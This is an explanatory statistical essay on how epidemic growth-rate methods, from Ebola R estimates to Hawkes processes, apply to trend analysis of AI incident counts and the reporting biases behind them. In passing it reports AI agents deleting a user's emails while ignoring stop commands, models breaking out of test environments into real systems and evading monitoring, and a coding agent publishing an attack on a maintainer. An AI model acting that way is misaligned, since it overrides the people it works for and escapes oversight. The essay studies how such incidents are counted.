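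The two sets of intervals don't overlap in any of the three countries. Chance in transmission cannot explain this, because both studies looked at the same epidemic. Part of the answer is that R depends on the assumed time between infections as well as on the growth rate. If each case takes longer to infect others, it must infect more of them to produce the same growth. Althaus took an incubation period of 5.3 days and an infectious period of 5.6 days from a 1995 outbreak in Congo. With these values, a growth time of 21 days gives

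R = (1 + 5.3/21) · (1 + 5.6/21) = 1.59

The same growth time gives 2.04 with the longer periods that Taylor and colleagues used in their simulations. These figures almost exactly match the two estimates for Liberia, so the studies may well have agreed about how fast the epidemic was growing there.

The studies also measured different things in Guinea and Sierra Leone. Althaus assumed that control measures began to reduce transmission right after the first case, and his R describes the start of the epidemic. In his model, the reproduction number in Guinea had fallen to about 1 by the end of May. Taylor and colleagues assumed constant transmission, so their R is closer to an average over the fitted period. King and colleagues used data from several more weeks.

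Such disagreements were common. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 publications, found that studies using the same data at about the same time reported different reproduction numbers. It suggests that the estimates varied partly because models with different assumptions can fit the same counts equally well. An interval from any one model leaves out the uncertainty about which assumptions are right, even if the model accounts correctly for chance in transmission.

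Wide intervals could also fail as forecasts. Taylor and colleagues projected case counts eight weeks ahead. The later counts fell inside the projected range in Guinea and Sierra Leone, but far below it in Liberia. Taylor and colleagues think transmission in Liberia had probably already changed, because of control measures or changes in behaviour, or that the epidemic's structure differed from the model's.

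### The case for simple fits

Before the Ebola epidemic, Ma, Dushoff and colleagues defended simple curves in *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates* (2013). (Jonathan Dushoff also co-wrote the study by Taylor and colleagues.) They simulated epidemics with known growth rates and fitted curves to them, assuming Poisson errors. For counts of new cases, the logistic and Richards curves gave accurate growth rates up to the epidemic's peak, and a plain exponential curve did worse.

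Ma and colleagues knew that these fits treat chance in transmission as measurement error. But they objected that methods for separating the two need a great deal of data, and that researchers mostly use them for diseases that persist for years or decades. King and colleagues replied two years later that stochastic models were neither difficult nor especially slow to fit. Both positions have some support. King and colleagues fitted their model to a few months of data, but they had to fix the incubation period, the infectious period and the reporting rate in advance. The counts contained too little information to determine the reporting rate together with the starting conditions.

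Simple fits also do better when only a small share of cases enters the counts. Suppose that a fraction p of infections does. The Poisson variance then grows by a factor of 1/p, while the randomness of the outbreak itself stays the same. For a long series in the birth-and-death model, this changes the factor by which the interval is too narrow from F = (R + 1)/(R − 1) to

√(1 + p · (F² − 1))

With R = 2, the factor is 3 if every infection enters the counts, but only 1.08 if 2% do. Ma's example is deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic. About 2% of those who fell ill died, so it is reasonable to ignore randomness in transmission when fitting a curve to deaths. The interval is then nearly right because deaths capture so few of the infections, and it is much wider than one from a full count of cases would be.

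With the values that King and colleagues simulated, R = 1.4 and p = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. If cases missing at random were the only measurement noise, a nominal 99% interval from weekly counts would contain the truth about two times in three. That is much better than the 25% from running totals.

Later researchers have largely taken the advice about running totals. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data*, for example, describes fitting a logistic curve to daily new cases because running totals can lead to overconfident results. The fit uses negative binomial errors, which allow for overdispersion. In simulations by Němcová and colleagues, intervals that allowed for overdispersion came close to their nominal coverage. They also reanalysed weekly Ebola counts from Guinea, four weeks at a time. The Poisson intervals for R rarely included 1, so an analyst would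 nearly always have been confident that the epidemic was growing or shrinking. When they allowed for overdispersion, the intervals often included 1.

This success carries over only partly to trend lines. Němcová and colleagues calculated each period's expected count from the actual counts before it, so a chance rise in one week also raises the expected count for the next. A trend line does not adjust to earlier counts in this way. When early chance variation produces a smooth path with the wrong slope, a correction based on scatter barely widens the interval.

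More data do not necessarily help either. *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number* tested several methods on simulated epidemics. Even when the data had no noise, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 46% to 96% after six weeks of data, depending on the method, and from 25% to 75% after fifteen. As the series grew longer, the intervals became narrower and excluded the true value more often. Since the data had no noise, the cause must lie in the methods' assumptions, so a better treatment of chance would not remove it.

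### Recent comparisons of stochastic and deterministic fits

Research since 2025 has examined more closely why independent noise is a poor substitute for chance in transmission. In *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025) simulated 100 outbreaks in a population of 1,000 for each of 16 combinations of transmission and recovery rates. They fitted a deterministic curve to the number of people infectious each day, then used several methods to build regions that should contain the true pair of rates 68% of the time.

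One common method adds independent random errors to the fitted curve, refits it many times, and uses the spread of the estimates to draw a region around them. With errors of 10%, these regions contained the true rates between 0% and 28% of the time. With errors of 20%, they did so between 1% and 74% of the time. The method did worst when R was low, and at R = 2 the regions contained the true rates only 1% of the time with the smaller errors and 4% with the larger ones. When Mattamira and Prosper Feldman instead simulated every infection and recovery, the regions contained the true rates between 63% and 77% of the time for all 16 combinations.

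They also tested whether the independent errors merely had the wrong size or shape. They took the deviations of simulated outbreaks from the deterministic curve and added them back to the curve in random order. This gave each day's errors a realistic distribution, but coverage was at most 5%. In a real outbreak, days above the curve tend to follow one another, and shuffling removes this pattern. A much simpler change, moving the whole curve earlier or later by a random amount and making it higher or lower, gave a coverage of 60% to 79%.

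These figures overstate the problem for counts of new cases. Someone who is infectious for ten days appears in about ten daily values, so the number of infectious people has some of the same problems as a running total. The population was also small.

An interval can therefore be narrow even when the estimate is inaccurate. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) reports that intervals produced by repeatedly refitting artificial data could miss the true value, even when they were relatively narrow, if the series was short and the noise strong.

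Goldstein, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *The Signal is Not Flushed Away*, used simulated measurements of virus in wastewater from small communities to compare a stochastic model with its deterministic counterpart. In their main scenarios, 20 people in a population of 1,000 were infected at the start. Both models allowed R to change every week. The stochastic model gave wider intervals and more accurate estimates of R, which is evidence against the defence that simple fits at least get the estimate right on average. With R free to change weekly, a deterministic model has to treat a chance rise or fall in infections as a change in R, and the deterministic fits did show changes that were too large.

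The two models also differed on real data from student housing at the University of California, Irvine, in early 2022. The deterministic model's 95% intervals for R sometimes lay entirely above 1, which would indicate a growing outbreak. The stochastic model's intervals never did. In the simulations, even the stochastic model's 80% intervals typically contained the true value slightly less than 80% of the time. Goldstein and colleagues suspect this is partly because their model ignores changes in how much virus a person sheds during an infection.

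## How does an AI incident get into a count, and how can reporting create a trend?

In the Ebola simulations by King and colleagues, every case had the same 20% chance of being reported throughout the outbreak. When the reporting rate is constant, reported cases grow as fast as actual ones. Nobody knows the reporting rate for AI incidents, and it can change whenever an editor searches another country's news or a company goes through its old logs.

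In February 2026, an AI agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, found 112 posts about it on X and merged them into one incident. Their method became the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the same event among the entries added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The database numbers entries in the order they are added. The event is incident 1542, dated 23 February, and incident 1536 happened on 1 June, so the entry was added more than three months after the event.

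### Human editors and old news

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its *Apps and Summaries* page links to the review queue. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) explains that human editors check each entry against public sources such as journalism and research. Several reports about one event count as one incident.

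The editors also decide what counts as one event. Two Florida scams that each used a fake picture of a missing dog have separate entries. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and those bans share a single entry.

The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton, who compiled the list, warns that clusters in it partly reflect what he and his colleagues researched in those months. After reading about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the local news and then worked backwards in time. Thirteen of the 148 titles name Kosovo and two more concern its politicians, together about one in ten. The search does not explain the whole cluster, since nine of these 15 events happened in the six weeks before the vote on 7 June.

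The list gives the date of each event, but only a three-month window for its entry. The time between the two is therefore a range:

| When the event happened | Entries | Of these, about Kosovo | Time from event to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 | 8 | up to 3 months |
| February to April 2026 | 28 | 1 | up to 6 months |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 28 | 6 | 3 to 11 months |
| January to July 2025 | 20 | 0 | 9 to 19 months |
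| 2020 to 2024 | 12 | 0 | 20 months to 6½ years |
| No date given | 4 | 0 | unknown |

Only 56 of the 148 events are known to have happened in the same three months they were added to the database. At least 60 were three months old or more when they were added. Two entries are dated 1 January 2020, which is probably a placeholder for an unknown day.

An analyst can arrange these entries in two ways, and both distort the trend. Counting by date of entry mixes new events with old ones and makes the series depend on the editors' work. The roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new entries, the next one covers 108, and the one for February to April 2026 covers 109. The rise from 109 to 148 is 36%, but it would be 22% without the 15 Kosovo entries. Even that comparison is flawed, because Atherton was already searching Balkan news for missed incidents in the earlier period.

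Counting incidents by the date of the event undercounts the most recent months, because some incidents are entered late. A count of the events of February to April made at the beginning of May missed 28 that were entered later, and more have been added since. On the database's page for *Large language model developers*, a case from 22 April 2026 is number 1783, while the last July entry is number 1618, so the case was added later. Statisticians can correct for late entries if the delays follow a stable pattern, but a deliberate search through old news disrupts that pattern.

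Totals for past years also change as editors add incidents late. Our World in Data took its annual totals from a Stanford report, the AI Index, in April 2026, so its figure for 2025 cannot include the 41 incidents from that year that entered the database between May and July 2026. The 2025 and 2024 totals in that series are not directly comparable, because editors had had four months since the end of 2025 to add missing incidents, but sixteen months since the end of 2024.

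Other trackers inherit these features. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models sort the database's reports into categories. Because both sources use the same reports, a rise in both in the same month is only one piece of evidence.

### Software that reads the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to collect AI incidents. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on a large database of news articles, groups articles about the same event into one entry, and uses AI to summarize and classify the event.

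The total includes hazards as well as incidents. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. Of the 17 newest entries in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards, including a warning from the UN's human rights chief and the launch of a Meta agent that can book flights. Two of the eight appear to cover the same announcement, in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development.

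An entry's date can reflect when the news appeared rather than when the event happened. The entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the breaches took place between April and July. A news story about an incident count can also be counted as an incident. When newspapers reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, the monitor logged the story as an incident under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

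The monitor's total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026, but the OECD's page showed about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September. Either the OECD had removed or merged entries, or the page covered a different selection. By 31 October the OECD total was about 18,712, an increase of 23 entries a day from the first figure or 37 a day from the second.

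### Screenshots on X

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. It also includes related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the prototype in four steps and applied it to posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

1. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with signs of scheming or a shocked reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
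2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly about something else, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. Software and human reviewers merged posts about the same incident, which left 698 incidents.

Without merging, the deletion of Yue's emails would have made up an eighth of the 895. But merging can also go wrong. The reviewers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as separate incidents, even though two of them, from October and December, reported the same deleted database, and another was a follow-up to a report of a wiped codebase. This adds only a few to the 698, but it means the daily series partly follows when people post rather than when incidents happen.

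Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counts. If a slightly stricter model scored a fifth of these at 4, the total would fall by 15%. Changing the model could therefore shift the series unless the Observatory also rescores the old posts.

Later figures are hard to reconcile with the prototype's. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. But the prototype had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the July figure was well above 300, the Observatory must have changed its method or revised its earlier counts.

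An incident enters this count only if someone notices it, recognises it as significant and posts about it on X. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the more than 1,600 cases recorded in 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality prevents many professionals from sharing transcripts. They also point out that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. But their method excludes incidents in experiments, so it would leave out incident 1604 in the database, in which OpenAI models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026.

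### The growth of a count is the sum of two growth rates

Suppose that I(t) incidents happen per month on average, and that a fraction p(t) of them enters a count. The expected count is then

C(t) = I(t) · p(t)

The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Therefore

growth rate of reported incidents = growth rate of incidents + growth rate of the reporting rate

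Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every month for a year. At the start, 5% of them enter a database, and by the end 10% do, because the editors have found better sources. The monthly count doubles from 50 to 100. The number of incidents doesn't grow, but the reporting rate grows at ln 2, or 0.69 a year, so the count also grows at 0.69 a year.

The formula for the standard error, 1/√(N·V), gives the interval that an analyst would publish. The table applies it to the same year with fewer and with more incidents:

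| Incidents per month, constant | Reported during the year | Estimated growth rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 0.69 | −0.05 to 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 866 | 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 8,656 | 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.77 |

Each interval is correct for the growth rate of the count, but only the first contains the true growth rate of incidents, which is zero, and only because it is so wide. More data narrows the interval around the count's growth rate rather than that of incidents.

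An analyst cannot tell from the counts alone how much of their growth comes from reporting, and simulating chance more carefully, as Taylor and colleagues did for Ebola, would not help. The analyst needs other evidence, such as counts of a type of incident that almost always becomes public.

Reporting can also hide growth. If editors only have time for about 40 entries a month and the number of incidents doubles, the count stays level while the share of incidents recorded halves. A flat count from a small team is weak evidence that incidents have stopped increasing.

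### Which denominator?

Many people try to solve this problem by dividing the count by something else that is growing. The obvious choice is the amount of AI use. The number of incidents equals the amount of use multiplied by the incidents per use, so the growth rate splits once more:

growth rate of reported incidents = growth in use + growth in incidents per use + growth in the reporting rate

We need the sum of the first two terms to know how much harm AI does, but the second term alone to know whether AI systems are becoming safer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that isolating the second term for scheming would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which posts on X cannot provide.

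The volume of AI news is easier to measure. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This means only that other AI news grew faster. More articles about investment or new products would lower the share even if the amount of harm stayed the same. But the share does correct for one cause of a rising count, which is that more journalists are writing about AI.

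Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last month of their data, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up, the 1.7-fold rise is about a third of the 4.9-fold rise.

The other two thirds could still come from reporting. Dividing by the number of posts corrects for a general increase in talk about AI, but not for a change in who posts or how often they attach a screenshot good enough to score 5. Companies also released several new coding agents during those months, and OpenClaw appeared in November. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies could all have contributed.

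### What companies find in their own records

Unlike outsiders, companies can count the occasions when nothing went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. If the incidents were independent, that count would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. But they weren't fully independent, because in all three someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.

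The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic then searched more widely and in August found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, which makes the rate look about 2,500 times lower than before. The rate fell without the models becoming safer, because the two denominators covered different kinds of runs. The first included only runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts it. Most of the transcripts in the second probably came from runs in which a model could not.

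Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic began its first review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. As a result, the two companies disclosed incidents within nine days, and a chart of disclosures shows a sudden increase even though the incidents dated from several different months.

The number of internal cases under review is far larger than any public count for the same months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises Mills's reporting and says these include attempts to escape test environments and to get around monitoring. Some come from tests in which staff deliberately provoked the models to misbehave, others come from the real world, and many are not public.

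Adding such cases to a public series could change it greatly. If the companies published 1% of 20,000 cases and each became an entry, the AI Incident Database would gain 200 entries, more than it added from May to July. But the editors could also combine those cases into a few entries. Parekh mentions a report that OpenAI's agents had sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June, which could be counted as one incident or thousands.

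The share of incidents that a company counts internally depends on how much material it searches. *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. More such discoveries would raise the number of known incidents for the first half of 2026 even if no new incidents have occurred since.

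Company policy also affects the count. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and revealed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Disclosures from before and after that date do not form one consistent series.

### New legal duties to report

Laws are beginning to add compulsory reports to these voluntary ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first requests under the Act to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, about agents that had escaped their test environments. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's Senate Bill 53 among other recent laws that deal with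 loss of control over AI.

A new legal duty to report incidents can raise the reporting rate abruptly, and the jump can look like steady growth when a trend line is fitted across it. Suppose the number of incidents each month stays constant, but ten a month are reported before the duty takes effect and thirty a month afterwards. A Poisson regression fitted to the six months before and the six months after gives a growth rate of 0.13 a month, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.17. Incidents would seem to double about every five months, although only the reporting rate has changed.

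Deadlines would also shorten the delay between an incident and its report. At least 60 of the 148 entries in the AI Incident Database came three months or more after the event. If regulators published reports within weeks, counts by event date would fill up faster for the newest months than they had for earlier ones, which would look like a further rise in incidents.

Neither effect is certain, because a report to a regulator does not automatically become public. All three counts depend on news, submissions or posts, so they would change only if the regulator, the company or a journalist published the case. A company might disclose less publicly once it can report confidentially. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists disclosure standards among the questions that the summer's incidents left open.

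In the long run, a reporting duty could make growth easier to measure. If the definition of a serious incident stays fixed and companies comply at a steady rate, the share of incidents reported stays nearly constant, so the count grows about as fast as the incidents do. But an analyst would have to start the series after companies had adjusted to the duty, and losing the earlier data would widen the interval around the growth estimate.

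## Do AI incidents cause further incidents, as infections do?

Demographic noise in the epidemic sense arises only when events cause further events. Ebola patients infect other people, but a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations does not cause another lawyer to do the same. Counts of AI incidents can still vary more than expected under a Poisson model, for other reasons.

An invented database of 300 incidents over two years lets us compare these reasons. The expected count doubles every year, from about 6 in the first month to about 22 in the last, so the growth rate is 0.69 a year. If the incidents are independent, the formula 1/√(N·V) gives a standard error of 0.105 and a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.90. How much wider the interval should be depends on how the 300 incidents came about.

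### Independent events from growing use

In the simplest case, more people use AI, and each use carries a small, independent risk of an incident. If one robotaxi trip in 100,000 ends in a reported incident, 600,000 trips in a month lead to 6 incidents on average, and 2.2 million trips lead to 22. Incidents grow exponentially because trips do. No incident makes another more likely, so there is no demographic noise, and the Poisson interval is right as long as use follows a smooth curve.

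### One cause, several incidents

Sometimes the causes are independent, but one cause leads to several entries. For example, a single fraud ring may run the same fake advert in five countries. Suppose λ causes arise per month on average, and each leads to a random number S of entries. The monthly count then has a mean of λ · E[S] and a variance of λ · E[S²], where E[S] is the average cluster size and E[S²] is the average of its square. Therefore

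dispersion ratio = E[S²] / E[S]

If every cause leads to exactly two entries, the ratio of the average squared size to the average size is 4/2 = 2. If nine causes in ten lead to one entry and the tenth leads to eleven, the average size is still 2, but the average square is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 121 = 13, so the ratio is 6.5. The standard error then grows by a factor of √6.5, or about 2.5, and the 300 entries contain as much information as about 46 independent ones.

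Because the formula squares the size of each cluster, one large cluster can dominate the dispersion ratio. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rated 895 posts as credible, and 112 of these were about the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. Those 112 posts add 112²/895 = 14 to the ratio, and the other incidents bring it to at least 15. A Poisson fit to posts would therefore give a standard error almost four times too small. Merging posts about the same incident solves this problem, but it does not remove clusters of separate incidents with a common cause.

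### Incidents that trigger incidents

An incident can also lead to others, as when a fraudster reads about a scam and tries it. The usual model for this is the Hawkes process, in which some incidents occur spontaneously at a background rate and every incident raises the rate of further ones for a while. The branching ratio n is the average number of incidents that each one triggers directly. If n is below 1 and the background rate is constant, n is also the share of all incidents that earlier ones triggered, as *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) explains.

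Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, describes the same model as a set of independent clusters. Each spontaneous incident starts a chain, which contains 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) incidents on average. With n = 0.5 the average chain has 2 incidents and the average squared size is 8, so the cluster formula gives a ratio of 8/2 = 4. The general result, which Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, use to estimate n, is

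long-run dispersion ratio = 1/(1 − n)²

The standard error therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − n), which is 1.25 for n = 0.2, 2 for n = 0.5 and 5 for n = 0.8.

Even so, this is not yet an epidemic. When n is below 1, every chain of incidents dies out, so sustained growth has to come from the background rate, for example because more people use AI. Random variation in one chain soon stops affecting the count. It would have a lasting effect, as early variation does in a growing outbreak, only if n were above 1.

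### Shared shocks

A new agent product can raise the chance of many incidents for months. Suppose a month's expected count is 12, and shocks like this typically move it up or down by 40%. Independent scatter contributes 12 to the variance and the shocks contribute (0.4 × 12)² = 23, so the dispersion ratio is about 3. With 120 expected incidents a month, the same shocks would give a ratio of about 20, so the Poisson interval understates the uncertainty by more in a larger database.

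Neighbouring months also move together, because people don't stop using a product after four weeks. Let ρ be the correlation between the deviations from the trend in one month and the next. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. If the correlation fades to ρ² after two months and ρ³ after three, adding up the correlations in both directions gives

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

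A correlation of ρ between successive periods multiplies the standard error by about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 1.7 for ρ = 0.5 and 3 for ρ = 0.8. Overdispersion increases it further, so with a dispersion ratio of 3 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is about √(3 × 3) = 3 times the Poisson one. The formula applies to long series. In a straight-line fit to only six periods, a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the standard error by about 1.2.

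| How the 300 incidents arise | Standard error grows by | 95% interval for growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 0.49 to 0.90 | 9 to 17 months |
| In clusters of 1 or 11 | 2.5 | 0.17 to 1.22 | 7 to 49 months |
| With triggering, n = 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 to 1.10 | 8 to 29 months |
| With shocks of 40%, ρ = 0.5 | 3 | 0.08 to 1.31 | 6 months to 9 years |

### Why daily counts miss slow clusters

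Measuring the scatter and widening the interval to match solves this problem only if most of each cluster falls within one counting period. The dispersion ratio for a period is 1 plus the average number of other incidents in that period that belong to the same cluster as a given incident.

Suppose each cause leads to ten incidents at random times over 30 days. Every incident then belongs with nine others, but on average only 0.3 of them fall on the same day. The daily ratio is 1.3, although the long-run ratio is 10. A correction based on daily scatter would leave the standard error too small by a factor of √(10/1.3), or 2.8. Slow triggering is even harder to see:

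| Counting period | Dispersion ratio, ten incidents spread over 30 days | Dispersion ratio, triggering with n = 0.5 and an average delay of two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| Week | 2.9 | 1.35 |
| 90 days | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Long run | 10 | 4 |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.80 in their daily incident counts. That ratio makes the standard error 1.34 times the Poisson one, but it accounts only for what happens within a day. If agent failures come in waves that last for weeks, the right factor could be much larger.

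Longer counting periods capture more of each cluster but leave fewer periods for measuring the scatter. Two years contain 730 days but only eight quarters. Hardiman and Bouchaud describe the same trade-off for price changes in financial markets and recommend a window long enough to cover most of the correlation.

Collecting data for longer reduces the error in n only slowly. Herrera-Marín considered a process in which some triggering has very long delays. Replacing the slowest triggering with just enough spontaneous events to keep the average the same produces a record that is nearly impossible to tell from the original. For such processes, halving the error in n can take a record more than eight times as long, compared with four times as long for ordinary estimates.

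### Measured triggering in crime and cyberattacks

There appears to be no published estimate of n for AI incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, considered Hawkes processes for entries in the AI Incident Database, but the data were too sparse to fit them reliably. The closest evidence comes from other fields and is mixed.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites two studies as evidence that one cyberattack can trigger another. One found contagion in attacks on key internet services, and the other found that Hawkes models describe data breaches more realistically than Poisson models do. But a newly discovered software flaw can also lead to many attacks at about the same time without any of them causing another. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process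 with external excitation* (2023) therefore includes both triggering and external causes in one model.

*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) examined alerts from software that detects network intrusions. The estimated triggering was substantially smaller in the full data than in a 1% sample, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process whose rate changes smoothly. The remaining triggering appeared mostly at very short time scales and faded as the counting windows grew from 1 to 15 minutes.

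Copycat crime is a closer parallel to fraud, because people choose to imitate what they have heard about. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, fitted a Hawkes model to 200 shootings between 1966 and 2024, grouped by whether the perpetrator died at the scene. They estimated that each shooting whose perpetrator survived triggered an average of 0.34 shootings in which the perpetrator died (interval 0.09 to 0.80). Their estimates for the other three combinations of survival and death were between 0.02 and 0.14.

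Weighted by the number of shootings of each kind, the average is about 0.24 triggered shootings per shooting, which would make the standard error of a trend about 1.3 times the Poisson one. But the model allowed only values between 0 and 1, so it would have given a positive average even without any contagion.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether mass shootings are contagious. Diouane and Silver report that one study found an effect lasting about two weeks, while two replications with the same data found none. Towers, who led the first study, attributes the disagreement to whether researchers group the events into time bins. Another study found that nearly 80% of copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, with an average gap of about eight years. A model of contagion over days or weeks would miss most of these copycat attacks.

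Shared shocks can also look like triggering. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) raises the concern that the economic cycle, which affects many firms at once, distorts the estimated branching ratio, n. An earlier study of US stock-index futures had estimated n at about 0.65 for 2010. Hardiman and Bouchaud found that the estimate rose towards 1 as they lengthened the counting window, because their model attributes every slow change in activity to triggering. A high n fitted to AI incidents would therefore not prove that people copy them.

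### Triggered incidents and triggered reports

In February 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post in which Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran an article about it. Abraham and colleagues use the article as an example of public demand for such statements. Even if the article caused no fraud, it may well have prompted victims to come forward and journalists to look for more cases.

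On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. Two days later, a robot from a different company, Coco, did the same. The first crash is very unlikely to have caused the second, though it may have made the second more newsworthy.

Triggered reports widen the interval for the growth of a count just as triggered incidents do. But if each incident directly triggers 0.5 more on average (n = 0.5), preventing one spontaneous incident prevents an average of two, including itself, compared with only one if reports trigger reports but incidents don't trigger incidents.

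Event dates can help separate triggered incidents from increased reporting. A triggered incident must happen after the one that triggered it, but news coverage also brings out older cases. If many of the entries added after a prominent story describe events from before it, as some of the Kosovo entries do, the news coverage explains those entries.

In a few recorded cases, one AI incident led to another. In February 2026, an AI coding agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. The news site Ars Technica covered the affair, then retracted its article because it had presented apparently AI-generated text as quotations from the maintainer. Atherton lists these as separate incidents, but the second could not have happened without the first. This link is easy to see only because the article was about the first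 incident.

### Vehicle crashes and court filings

Crashes and other failures of autonomous vehicles come closest to independent events. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 such incidents over 128 months. No incidents occurred in 57% of the months, compared with the 56% expected for independent events at the same average rate. No month had more than four. These figures imply a monthly dispersion ratio between 0.95 and 1.45.

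Yet Abraham and colleagues report that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in their two case studies, autonomous vehicles and deepfakes. For vehicles, this figure must refer to news reports. There were 565 of them, or 7.5 per incident, and they come in clusters even though the incidents are nearly Poisson.

A crash can even make further crashes less likely. Uber suspended all its autonomous driving after a fatal crash in 2018, and Cruise left the market after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. So the epidemic analogy fails for crashes and gives little reason to widen the interval. Still, 75 incidents are too few to rule out slow clusters, and a software fault could affect a whole fleet. Baidu robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped in traffic during a system failure.

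False citations in court filings also look mostly independent, because they involve different lawyers in unrelated cases. One could still lead to another. An Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that an AI system had invented, and other lawyers could cite its ruling. But batch entry by editors is a simpler explanation for the clusters in the database. Five of the seven entries numbered 1571 to 1577 in Atherton's list concern false citations or quotations, and editors evidently added them together, although the events took place between August 2024 and October 2025. A Poisson fit should therefore work fairly well for counts by event date if the reporting rate is steady, but not for counts by entry date.

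### Agents and deepfakes

One user's agent deleting files does not cause another user's agent to do so, but both users may have installed the same new product. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four major releases in November 2025 alone and further models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in February 2026. Shared shocks such as these releases are the most likely source of extra scatter in these data. The releases came so close together that the data contain hardly any quiet period for comparison.

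As with epidemics, the interval from a smooth fit to early agent incidents is probably too narrow, but for a different reason. An early rise may reflect one product launch, so an analyst should look for the extra uncertainty in correlation between months rather than in chains of cases.

The same applies to deepfakes. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users sexualise images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. xAI later restricted the feature. A count that included the weeks after the update would have risen steeply because of one company's decision.

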